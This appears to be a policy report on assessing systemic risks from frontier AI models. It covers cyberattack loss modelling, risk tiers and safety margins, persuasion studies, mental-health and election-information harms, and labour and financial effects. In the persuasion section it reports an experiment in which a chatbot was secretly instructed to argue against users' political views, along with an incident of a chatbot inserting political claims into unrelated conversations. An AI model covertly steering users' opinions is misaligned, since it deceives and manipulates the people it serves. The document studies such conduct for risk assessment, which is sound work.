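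The expected loss is an average over many years. In most years the hospitals lose nothing, but in a year with a successful attack they lose at least EUR 500 million, more than six times the top of the expected range. A fraud that costs EUR 40 million every year has the same average as a 2% yearly chance of losing EUR 2 billion, but hospitals can budget for the fraud. Over ten years, a yearly probability of 2 to 4% means an 18 to 34% chance of at least one successful attack. Doubling the yearly probability raises that chance to between 34 and 57%.

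The range can also omit the worst case. Suppose the same software flaw has a further one-in-a-thousand chance each year of disabling hospitals in several countries, at a cost of EUR 20 billion. This adds EUR 20 million to the expected loss, tripling the bottom of the range. None of these sums includes patient deaths. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures such extremes poorly, because they ask experts for estimates around an average. They suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount.

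The Code does not require this arithmetic. A signatory must estimate probability and severity, but may express the result as a rating such as "moderate" or "critical".

### What the published risk models have found

Murray and colleagues modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage, first without AI and then with it. They linked the estimates to two benchmarks, Cybench (a set of hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (a set of real software vulnerabilities). They combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws values from each uncertain range thousands of times and records the spread of results.

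In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage, with the largest relative increase in email fraud. No single factor explained the increases, as AI helped with the number of attacks in some scenarios and with their quality in others. Estimated risk was significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every benchmark task. Models have since moved closer to that level. The best model in the study solved 55% of Cybench, but by July 2026 models were solving about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark as too easy for that reason.

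The study used human experts for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists it approached took part. For the other eight scenarios, a language model simulated five experts with different backgrounds. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Small differences compound in the total, so the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with the language model's. Two scenarios showed a fall in risk with current AI, which the study attributes partly to the language model narrowing the ranges it was given.

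Anterola and colleagues estimated that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to global cyber damage if anyone could pay to use it. About 73% of this would come from phishing, payment fraud and ordinary malware, and the remaining $18.25 billion from more skilled attackers. The estimate excludes the help that AI gives defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the damage from the common attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

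Cyber risk is the easiest of the specified risks to quantify because attacks are frequent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the method that Murray and colleagues applied. The method is meant to cover all four specified risks, but work began with cyber because it is the easiest to quantify. When Anterola and colleagues applied their approach to biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a numerical limit.

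### The charge of false precision

One objection is that such figures are guesses made to look precise, and much of the evidence for this comes from the studies themselves. Anterola and colleagues chose most of their inputs themselves and adjusted the baseline figures so that they would add up to $500 billion. In the study by Murray and colleagues, one human expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

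They reply that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Two specialists may both call the hospital risk "moderate" when one means a 1% probability and the other means 10%. Once they write down the figures, they can argue about the number of attempts or the state of the backups. Other industries also had to start with judgement. US nuclear regulators use structured expert estimates, and aviation and nuclear power refined their methods over decades.

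Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, as Murray and colleagues also do, to make the judgement easier to correct. In these diagrams, each uncertain quantity depends on others through stated probabilities. If a new test shows that a model writes more convincing phishing emails, an analyst changes only the corresponding probability and the network recalculates the rest.

The reply justifies making the estimates, but not every use of them. An estimate can support a decision if the conclusion holds across the whole plausible range. Anterola and colleagues conclude that unrestricted public access would cause more than $1 billion of extra harm a year, even if global cyber damage is only $100 billion. Their conclusion about access for vetted customers changes with the assumptions, so it cannot support a release decision. A central estimate just below the limit is likewise not enough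 for a provider to declare a risk acceptable.

### Risk tiers and the safety margin

For each specified risk, a signatory must define risk tiers in its Framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, although they may also include propensities or risk estimates. At least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The signatory also states in the Framework which safeguards each tier requires and when it expects to reach the next one.

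Companies' existing cyber thresholds show how hard it is to make a tier measurable. In a comparison by Jackson and colleagues, Microsoft's threshold refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers, including those who target critical infrastructure, and Google DeepMind's to additional harm "at severe scale". The start-up Magic is more concrete. One of its criteria is that the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that outsiders could check. A model would reach the lowest tier if it completed the 32-step attack in any attempt, with the budget, test setup and number of attempts fixed in advance.

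A safety margin is an allowance for being wrong. The Code requires it to reflect three kinds of uncertainty: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the assessment may have missed something, and the safeguards may fail. Ten failed attempts, for example, are weak evidence that a model cannot carry out an attack, because a model with a true success rate of 25% would still fail all ten about 6% of the time. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be. In the hospital example, suppose the provider adds a limit of EUR 100 million in expected yearly loss to its capability tiers. Its highest estimate, EUR 80 million, is under the limit. If the margin allows for the probability being twice as high, the estimate becomes EUR 160 million and exceeds the limit.

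The provider chooses the limit itself. A signatory may later revise its Framework if it records the reasons and sends the new version to the AI Office. CSET therefore somewhat overstates the constraint when it argues that defining criteria in advance is a safeguard because the company cannot then loosen them to suit a particular release.

Older industries have public limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites the US aviation rule that failures which prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In British nuclear power, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers often measure only the increase in risk over a baseline such as their previous model or a competitor's. This can hide a steady rise. If each of ten successive models adds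 10% to the risk and every provider treats 10% as negligible, the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high.

### Harms that depend on the number of users

Outside the four specified risks, a signatory may use "other appropriate" acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The Code does not require these criteria to be measurable or to include a level that the model has not reached. The signatory must still justify them, and an unacceptable risk still blocks release. But the AI Office would have a much harder time showing that a signatory has crossed a vague limit than a measurable one.

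Under the Code, a cyberattack on a power station or waterworks is a specified risk, but an accident at the same plant in which an operator trusts a model's wrong reading of a sensor usually is not, unless it involves hazardous materials or loss of control. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that the use of AI in critical systems is growing, and with it the risks of failure, misjudgement and overreliance. A signatory must report any serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, whatever its cause, within two days of learning that its model was involved. This is the shortest deadline for any incident.

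Capability tiers are poorly suited to such accidents, because the number of accidents also depends on how widely a model is used and how closely people check its output. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes yet cause more accidents if many more plants install it and operators stop checking its output. Similarly, if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 10 million conversations, this happens about 37 times a year at a million conversations a day, and about 36,500 times a year at a billion a day. The model's capabilities, and therefore its tier, are the same in both cases.

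The number of users matters for specified risks too. Anterola and colleagues estimate that most of the damage comes from common attacks that many people could carry out, so the total depends heavily on who has access. They therefore multiply the expected harm by a factor set by how the model is released. The factor is 1 for public access through a programming interface, below 1 for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for a downloadable model, because users can remove its safeguards.

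A signatory could include how widely a model is used in its criteria, since the Code lets tiers include other suitable metrics. For accidents, it could set a limit on the error rate multiplied by the number of installations that lack a human check. But the Code does not require this, and a tier based only on capability will not trigger a new decision when a model's audience grows from one million to one billion.

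One reason for the looser rule is that capability-based criteria are a poor fit for risks that model performance alone does not reveal, such as those to fundamental rights, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* concludes. Some researchers have proposed thresholds for harms such as discrimination, but a badly chosen tier could be worse than none, and others doubt that such harms can be expressed in risk-management terms at all.

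However, the looser rule covers harms that experts consider grave. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks. For five risks, they put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, even with practical countermeasures. Two of the five (dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks) largely overlap with the specified risks. The other three are environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. These are judgements about AI in general, not measurements of any model, but they give no reason to think the risks without mandatory tiers are minor.

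### Releasing, mitigating or withholding

A signatory may proceed only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must act first, for instance by adding safeguards, restricting access, or withholding or recalling the model. It then repeats the identification, analysis and comparison, because a safeguard can change the scenarios. If the provider in the hospital example limits the model's hacking functions to vetted security firms, it has to consider what happens when a criminal steals one of their accounts.

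Restricting access has to work very well to make a large difference. Under the central assumptions of Anterola and colleagues, attackers' effective access would have to fall to about 1.5% of what public release allows before the extra harm dropped below $1 billion a year. To show this reduction, a provider would need data on how often impostors pass its identity checks, how often users get around its safeguards and how well it protects the model from theft. Anterola and colleagues caution that such data may not be public for every safeguard.

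Recalling a model does little once the provider has released it for download. The provider can take down the official copy, but not the copies that users have already made and altered. The safety margin for such a release therefore has to cover whatever attackers might later learn to do with the model, even if they have larger budgets and better tools than the testers had.

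## Harm to society: manipulation, mental health and democratic life

Harm that works through people's beliefs, wellbeing or institutions is harder to measure than harm from a cyberattack on a hospital, which can count the operations it cancels. A voter may not know that a chatbot shifted their opinion, and a user in crisis may have been unwell long before their first conversation with one.

Before release, a provider can test how a model answers a set of prompts, or how much it influences volunteers in one session. To estimate an effect on society, the provider also needs to know how often such conversations occur among real users, how long the effect lasts and what would have happened without the model. Most of this information exists only after release. The Code allows for such information, since signatories assess a model's effects as well as its capabilities and may use surveys, community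 consultations and interviews with lay people.

Of the four specified risks, only harmful manipulation works mainly through people's minds. Risks to public mental health and democratic processes are on the wider list, which signatories only have to consider.

### Persuasion in a single conversation

AI systems can already out-persuade people who persuade for a living, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

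In the first experiment, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the control chat, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.6 more than the tournament's top performers and 8.2 more than a group of ordinary recruits.

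The AI's lead seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Coaching helped the debaters only a little. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, however, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. A model can therefore persuade without being accurate, so an assessor has to test accuracy separately.

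The AI was also better than human persuaders at changing what people did. In the last experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Most of the effect faded. In a follow-up five to ten months after the policy experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

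By spring 2026, AI systems would have met a risk tier for manipulation if a signatory had set it at "more persuasive than expert humans in a text conversation". But the people tested had volunteered for a study and stayed through a conversation on a topic they had not chosen.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a platform with the usual features of a commercial assistant and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups for another eight weeks.

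One group used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and at the end, people in one of them each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers also treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal. Covert persuasion shifted the hypothetical vote by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

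Both models on the platform could persuade people in a separate test, where one conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. A provider that had run only this test would have measured an effect 16 to 24 times as large as that of eight weeks of covert persuasion.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics for all participants, but 40% of the covert group never saw a mention. When the assistant did raise basic income, it wrote a median of 54 words about it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Even after adjusting for participants the message never reached, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068.

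Timing probably explains some of the gap too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among those who had an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, about three times the average. This comparison is only suggestive, because people's own behaviour determined whether they were in that subgroup.

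The experiment may understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, not its training, and participants knew that they might encounter persuasive material. It may also overstate the effect, because few people have firm views on basic income and the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. Even with this restrained approach, the covert group rated the assistant as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

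### From conversations to a population

The two sets of results are compatible because Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much a persuasive conversation changes opinion, while Velez and colleagues measured how much opinion changes in ordinary use. To estimate the effect on a population, an assessor has to multiply the number of people reached by the average change in each person's opinion and by the share of that change that lasts.

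In a hypothetical example, 5 million chatbot users oppose a ballot proposal. If a covert instruction applied to all of them has the average effect found in the experiment, 1 percentage point, the proposal gains 50,000 votes. If instead 2% of them have one openly persuasive conversation with an effect of 21 percentage points, the proposal gains 21,000 votes, before any of the effect fades. The covert method has a weaker effect per person but gains more votes because it applies to everyone. However, its confidence interval runs from a loss of 80,000 votes to a gain of 185,000, so the experiment doesn't establish whether it could change the result of a close election.

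The figures also apply to only some of the scenarios that a provider should write. One scenario is a hidden change to a chatbot's instructions. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. Another scenario is a campaign that uses a model to text voters without waiting for them to bring up politics. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly do this already. The Code's description of manipulation also includes high-stakes decision-makers. Neither team tested such people, and an assessor can infer little about a long private exchange with one minister from an average over thousands of voters.

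Opportunities for a model to influence voters vary with the election calendar. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 US conversations from one week in September. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for. Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up 0.002%, or about five conversations, which is too few for a precise estimate.

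On Election Day in November, more than 5% of US conversations were about elections or voting, ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People were also much more likely to want help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Many voters presumably have weak opinions about these contests, so an assessment based on a quiet week in September would miss the days and contests in which a biased model could have the most influence.

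A provider could therefore base its manipulation tiers on both a persuasion test and a limit on the share of users who receive one-sided political content in a week. It would measure that share separately during election campaigns.

### Distress and emotional dependence

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that the company's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million.

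| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* does the same calculation for the first two rows. The groups overlap, so the total is between 1.2 million and almost 3 million people. OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare", which is accurate as a share, but the number of people is larger than the population of many cities. The share also depends on whether users or messages are counted. Possible psychosis or mania appears in 0.07% of weekly users but in only 0.01% of messages.

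Both the shares and the totals are uncertain, because a detector for rare events produces many false alarms. Suppose that 560,000 of 800 million users are in such a crisis, and that the detector finds 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 504,000 people correctly and about 800,000 by mistake, so most of the people flagged would not be in crisis. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

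Even a perfect count would not show that the model had harmed anyone. Some people have suicidal thoughts in any given week whether or not they use a chatbot, and people in distress may be more likely to turn to one. The weekly rate could be the same whether the chatbot calmed these users or made them worse. To find the harm, an assessor needs to know what the rate would have been without the model. If it would have been 0.14% instead of 0.15%, the difference would be 80,000 people a week, but measurement error could easily hide an effect of that size.

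Much of OpenAI's other evidence is about the quality of answers. On more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, its automated tests rated 92% of the updated GPT-5 model's responses as meeting its standards, up from 27% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39 to 52% fewer undesired responses, although they agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. These tests are useful before release because they show whether a model responds as the company and its advisers think it should, but they don't measure whether users were better off a month later.

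The size of that improvement also matters in judging whether the risk is systemic. The two versions of GPT-5 were only months apart, and OpenAI attributes the change to post-training and product measures, not to greater capability. A provider could therefore argue, as with false statements, that the harm is not specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The counter-argument is that people confide more in a model that understands them better, but a weekly rate cannot confirm that either.

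Studies of usage logs have the same difficulty separating cause from effect. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes early results from Oxford researchers in which warmth from Claude was associated with more positive users. The warmth may have cheered people up, or cheerful people may have drawn warmer replies.

Researchers can only separate the two by randomly assigning people to different versions of a chatbot, or to none, and following them for weeks or months. Velez and colleagues showed that academics can do this on their own platform. A wellbeing trial could use the same design but vary how warmly the assistant responds or whether it suggests breaks, and compare participants' loneliness, sleep and time spent with other people.

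Such a trial could detect common effects but not rare emergencies. At a weekly rate of 0.15%, about five of the 3,160 participants would show signs of suicidal planning, far too few to compare groups. A provider could instead introduce a new safeguard for a random 10 million users first. At the same rate, about 15,000 of them would show such signs each week, enough to detect a modest change, and nobody would receive a worse model than the current one. The provider would still see only what people typed, so it would not know who later went to hospital or who stopped writing because they felt better.

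Anthropic has announced $5 million in grants for independent researchers to build open evaluations of how AI affects wellbeing. The company acknowledges that the industry is still working towards clear standards for how models should behave in conversations that affect users' wellbeing. Until such standards exist, two providers could report very different rates of user distress simply because they define it differently.

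### Elections and voting information

A chatbot can damage an election without persuading anyone, for instance by giving voters the wrong deadline. It can repeat the mistake to everyone in the state who asks, while an official who makes the same mistake misinforms only the people who call that office.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a large test before the US midterms. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to question ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The testers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

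In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or factually wrong, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained such errors, as did a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. When voting questions were asked in Spanish, 32% ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

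Error rates depend heavily on how an error is defined. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September on a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. The States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI and found that they directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Leaving out that link is a weakness, but it is less harmful than giving voters the wrong election date. The 5.9% in Gardner's test is the most relevant of these figures for assessing harm.

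Some chatbots have far more users than others, so a simple average across chatbots does not give the error rate that voters experience. If nine in ten voters who asked a question used a chatbot that was wrong 10% of the time, and the rest used one that was wrong a third of the time, about 12% of answers would be wrong. With the shares reversed, about 31% would be wrong. Outsiders can measure each chatbot's error rate, but the providers have the figures on how many people asked each one.

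The next steps are to find out who acted on a bad answer and whether they would have got a better one elsewhere. If a million voters asked about voting logistics, an error rate of 5.9% would mean 59,000 potentially harmful answers. If one recipient in 20 relied on the answer and lost the chance to vote, about 3,000 people would be affected, but the test supports only the 59,000 figure.

A fair assessment compares chatbots with what people would otherwise have used. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with an ordinary search engine would be "ecstatic". For elections, a research project at Stanford Impact Labs plans to test whether VoteMate, a nonpartisan assistant, gives voters the knowledge they need and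 how it compares with other tools.

Tests with fixed questions may also miss how answers vary between users and over time. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that researchers studying the answers voters receive consider it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. Products can also change during a campaign. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now had voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local election officials. Answers that testers collected earlier that month may not reflect what voters saw in the final two weeks of the campaign.

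### Joining the evidence after release

For all three kinds of harm, no single organisation holds enough data to measure the effect.

| Harm | Data only the provider holds | Data only others hold | Monitoring methods in the Code that could join them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Hidden instructions; how often users discuss politics; customers' use of the model for campaigns | Opinion surveys; voter records; signs of coordinated activity on other platforms | Joint studies with academics; monitoring of social media; tests by outside evaluators |
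| Distress and dependence | Content, length and frequency of a person's conversations; number of users | Medical records; causes of death; accounts from relatives and clinicians | Reporting channels; regular dialogue with affected groups; privacy-preserving analysis of logs |
| Voting information | Questions people really ask, by place and language; number of users | Current local rules; rejected ballots; complaints to election offices | User feedback; community-run evaluations; regular dialogue with election officials |

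A signatory must monitor its model after release and use the results to judge whether the risk is still acceptable. If it runs its own chatbot on the model, it must monitor the model there too. It must take the example methods in the table into account but does not have to use them.

The European Commission's text of the Code normally requires a signatory to give independent outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It does not require the signatory to share usage logs, so evaluators can test how the model would respond to a distressed teenager but cannot measure how many distressed teenagers consult it.

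Anthropic tested a way to share such information in spring 2026. It let groups at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Claude read the conversations to answer the researchers' questions, and the researchers received only categories and counts. The company could review their work for privacy, security, confidentiality and accuracy, but could not block unwelcome findings. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved tasks with real consequences for people, often legal or financial ones. This suggests that mistakes and bad advice matter more than they would if people used chatbots mostly for trivial tasks.

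The studies described in Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) covered only consumer accounts, so they would have missed a campaign or companion app that used Claude through its API. Each study also drew a separate random sample from a fixed period instead of following people over time, so it could not show whether a person was becoming more dependent.

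The wording of a question can also lead researchers to find problems that do not exist. If they ask Claude to name a fault in every conversation, it will name one even when the conversation is ordinary. Anthropic therefore advises against drawing conclusions about harm from questions that do not allow the answer "nothing notable". It removed all results from one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can check the categories against the conversations.

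Specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the data and failed, which suggests that providers can release aggregate findings on sensitive topics without exposing individuals. But Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive, and has not decided whether it can expand it.

Outsiders can check a company's conclusions once they have the data. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) used data that Anthropic had released and also found that people mostly seek information rather than voting recommendations. This checks Anthropic's analysis but not the underlying logs. When people download a model and run it on their own computers, the provider has no logs to share and has to learn about social effects from surveys, public forums and people who report harm.

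## Harm to the economy: jobs, financial stability and dependence on a few models

The Code lists economic security and concentration of power among the risks signatories must consider, but it does not define them or explain how to assess them. A frontier model could harm the economy by reducing the demand for workers, causing many financial firms to make the same mistake, or failing when thousands of companies depend on it. The evidence on jobs is the most extensive, and it shows how hard it is to trace an economic effect to a particular model.

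### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that companies leave empty when people quit.

That is about 5,000 layoffs a month. As of June 2026, Goldman's own modelling put the net loss in industries affected by AI at about 11,000 jobs a month. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that companies make much of the adjustment without announcing layoffs.

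The count can also include too much. A company with falling sales may prefer to blame AI, and one that is spending heavily on AI may cut staff to pay for it. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks job cuts, said in April that the money for these roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the people in them. His firm's figures also swing widely. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace people did not fall that much in five months, so the swing reflects companies' announcements more than the technology.

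Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in construction generally. Subtracting the layoffs from this figure would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the figure is a difference from a trend rather than a headcount, and the work ends when the buildings are finished.

### Studies with a comparison group

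Attributing job losses to AI requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compared occupations more and less exposed to AI, using payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

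The gap came mainly from reduced hiring. It persisted when the researchers left out technology firms and computer occupations, but it shrank when they controlled for education, and some of it began before ChatGPT. The gap was also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present it as an early warning, not an estimate of what AI caused, because anything else that affected the exposed occupations after 2022 would also contribute to the gap.

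*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compared employers that had adopted AI with those that had not. The researchers surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to government records. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours. Their data end in December 2024, before the release of today's much more capable models.

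Employers also choose whether to adopt AI, which can hide its effect on hiring. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found that early adopters of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, were hiring more people than other firms before Copilot came out. If Copilot had then reduced their hiring to the average, simply comparing the two groups after the release would have shown no difference.

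Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem by using contract review dates. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform where companies store their code, reviews large customers' contracts on a regular schedule. It set that schedule before it launched Copilot for businesses in January 2023, so a firm's review date was unrelated to its later hiring plans. A year after their reviews, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. Any difference in hiring between the two groups could therefore be attributed to Copilot.

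Among firms that adopted Copilot because of their review date, technical hiring fell by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%. Layoffs did not rise, and total technical headcount did not measurably change in the first year. The 16 fewer hires a quarter are about 0.2% of the average firm's 8,000 employees, which helps explain how a large effect on applicants can leave total employment almost unchanged.

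This is the strongest causal evidence of the three studies, but it covers only established firms and one product. Rejected applicants may have found work elsewhere, so the result does not measure job losses across the whole economy. Raymond and Dillon also estimate that a wider slump in these occupations accounts for at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022. Even the part due to Copilot cannot be attributed to one model, because Copilot first ran on OpenAI's Codex and later added other models.

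Studies that find no effect on jobs can also leave room for a substantial one. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) starts from surveys in which US workers spent 4.1 to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and saved 1.4 to 2.2% of their hours by doing so. It then tests a pessimistic case in which employers turn all the saved time into lower employment. In one comparison of occupations, employment would have to fall by 0.36 per unit of time spent using AI, and the data did not rule out a fall of up to 0.39. A second comparison did not exclude the pessimistic case either. The calculation rests on strong assumptions, including that AI use is proportional to measured exposure, but it means that a provider should not record "no detectable effect" as "no risk".

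### When many financial firms make the same mistake

Suppose five banks each have a 10% chance per year of badly misjudging the same type of loan. If their errors are independent, all five make the mistake in the same year about once in 100,000 years. If all five rely on one model and the error comes from that model, this happens once in ten years. Each bank's error rate is 10% in both cases, so inspecting one bank, or testing the model alone, would not reveal the difference.

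Trading adds a feedback loop, because if many firms' models sell on bad news, the price falls, and the models may treat the fall as a further reason to sell. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) recounts how simpler trading algorithms with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value in the Flash Crash of 2010.

Using models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different providers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations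 of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 yes-or-no questions, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, which could have affected the result.

How surprising this agreement is depends on how much agreement we would expect from unrelated models. Even they would share some errors, because many models often get the same hard questions wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excessive agreement can change drastically depending on the assumptions about question difficulty and the set of models compared.

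Better models also make fewer errors, which by itself makes joint failures less common. If two older models are each wrong 20% of the time, and the second is wrong in 30% of the cases where the first is (a 30% overlap), both fail together 6% of the time. If two newer models are each wrong 10% of the time but the overlap is 80%, joint failures rise to 8%. With an overlap of 50%, they fall to 5%. A provider would have to measure both the error rate and the overlap to know whether its new model made the financial system safer.

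Simulations of AI traders give mixed results. A survey of the research, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), describes a simulated market with up to 1,000 AI investors in which optimism spread and produced bubbles. In another simulation, similar instructions led the agents to behave alike. But experiments at the US Federal Reserve found that AI agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information, although instructions to maximise profit could make them herd. Supervisors need evidence from live markets, but none of the studies in the survey records coordination between firms in one.

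In its November 2026 assessment, the Bank of England warned that AI agents could amplify market swings and speed up withdrawals of deposits even if each agent worked as intended. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank believes systemically important functions still make limited use of such agents. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire used agents to support human decisions, some 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

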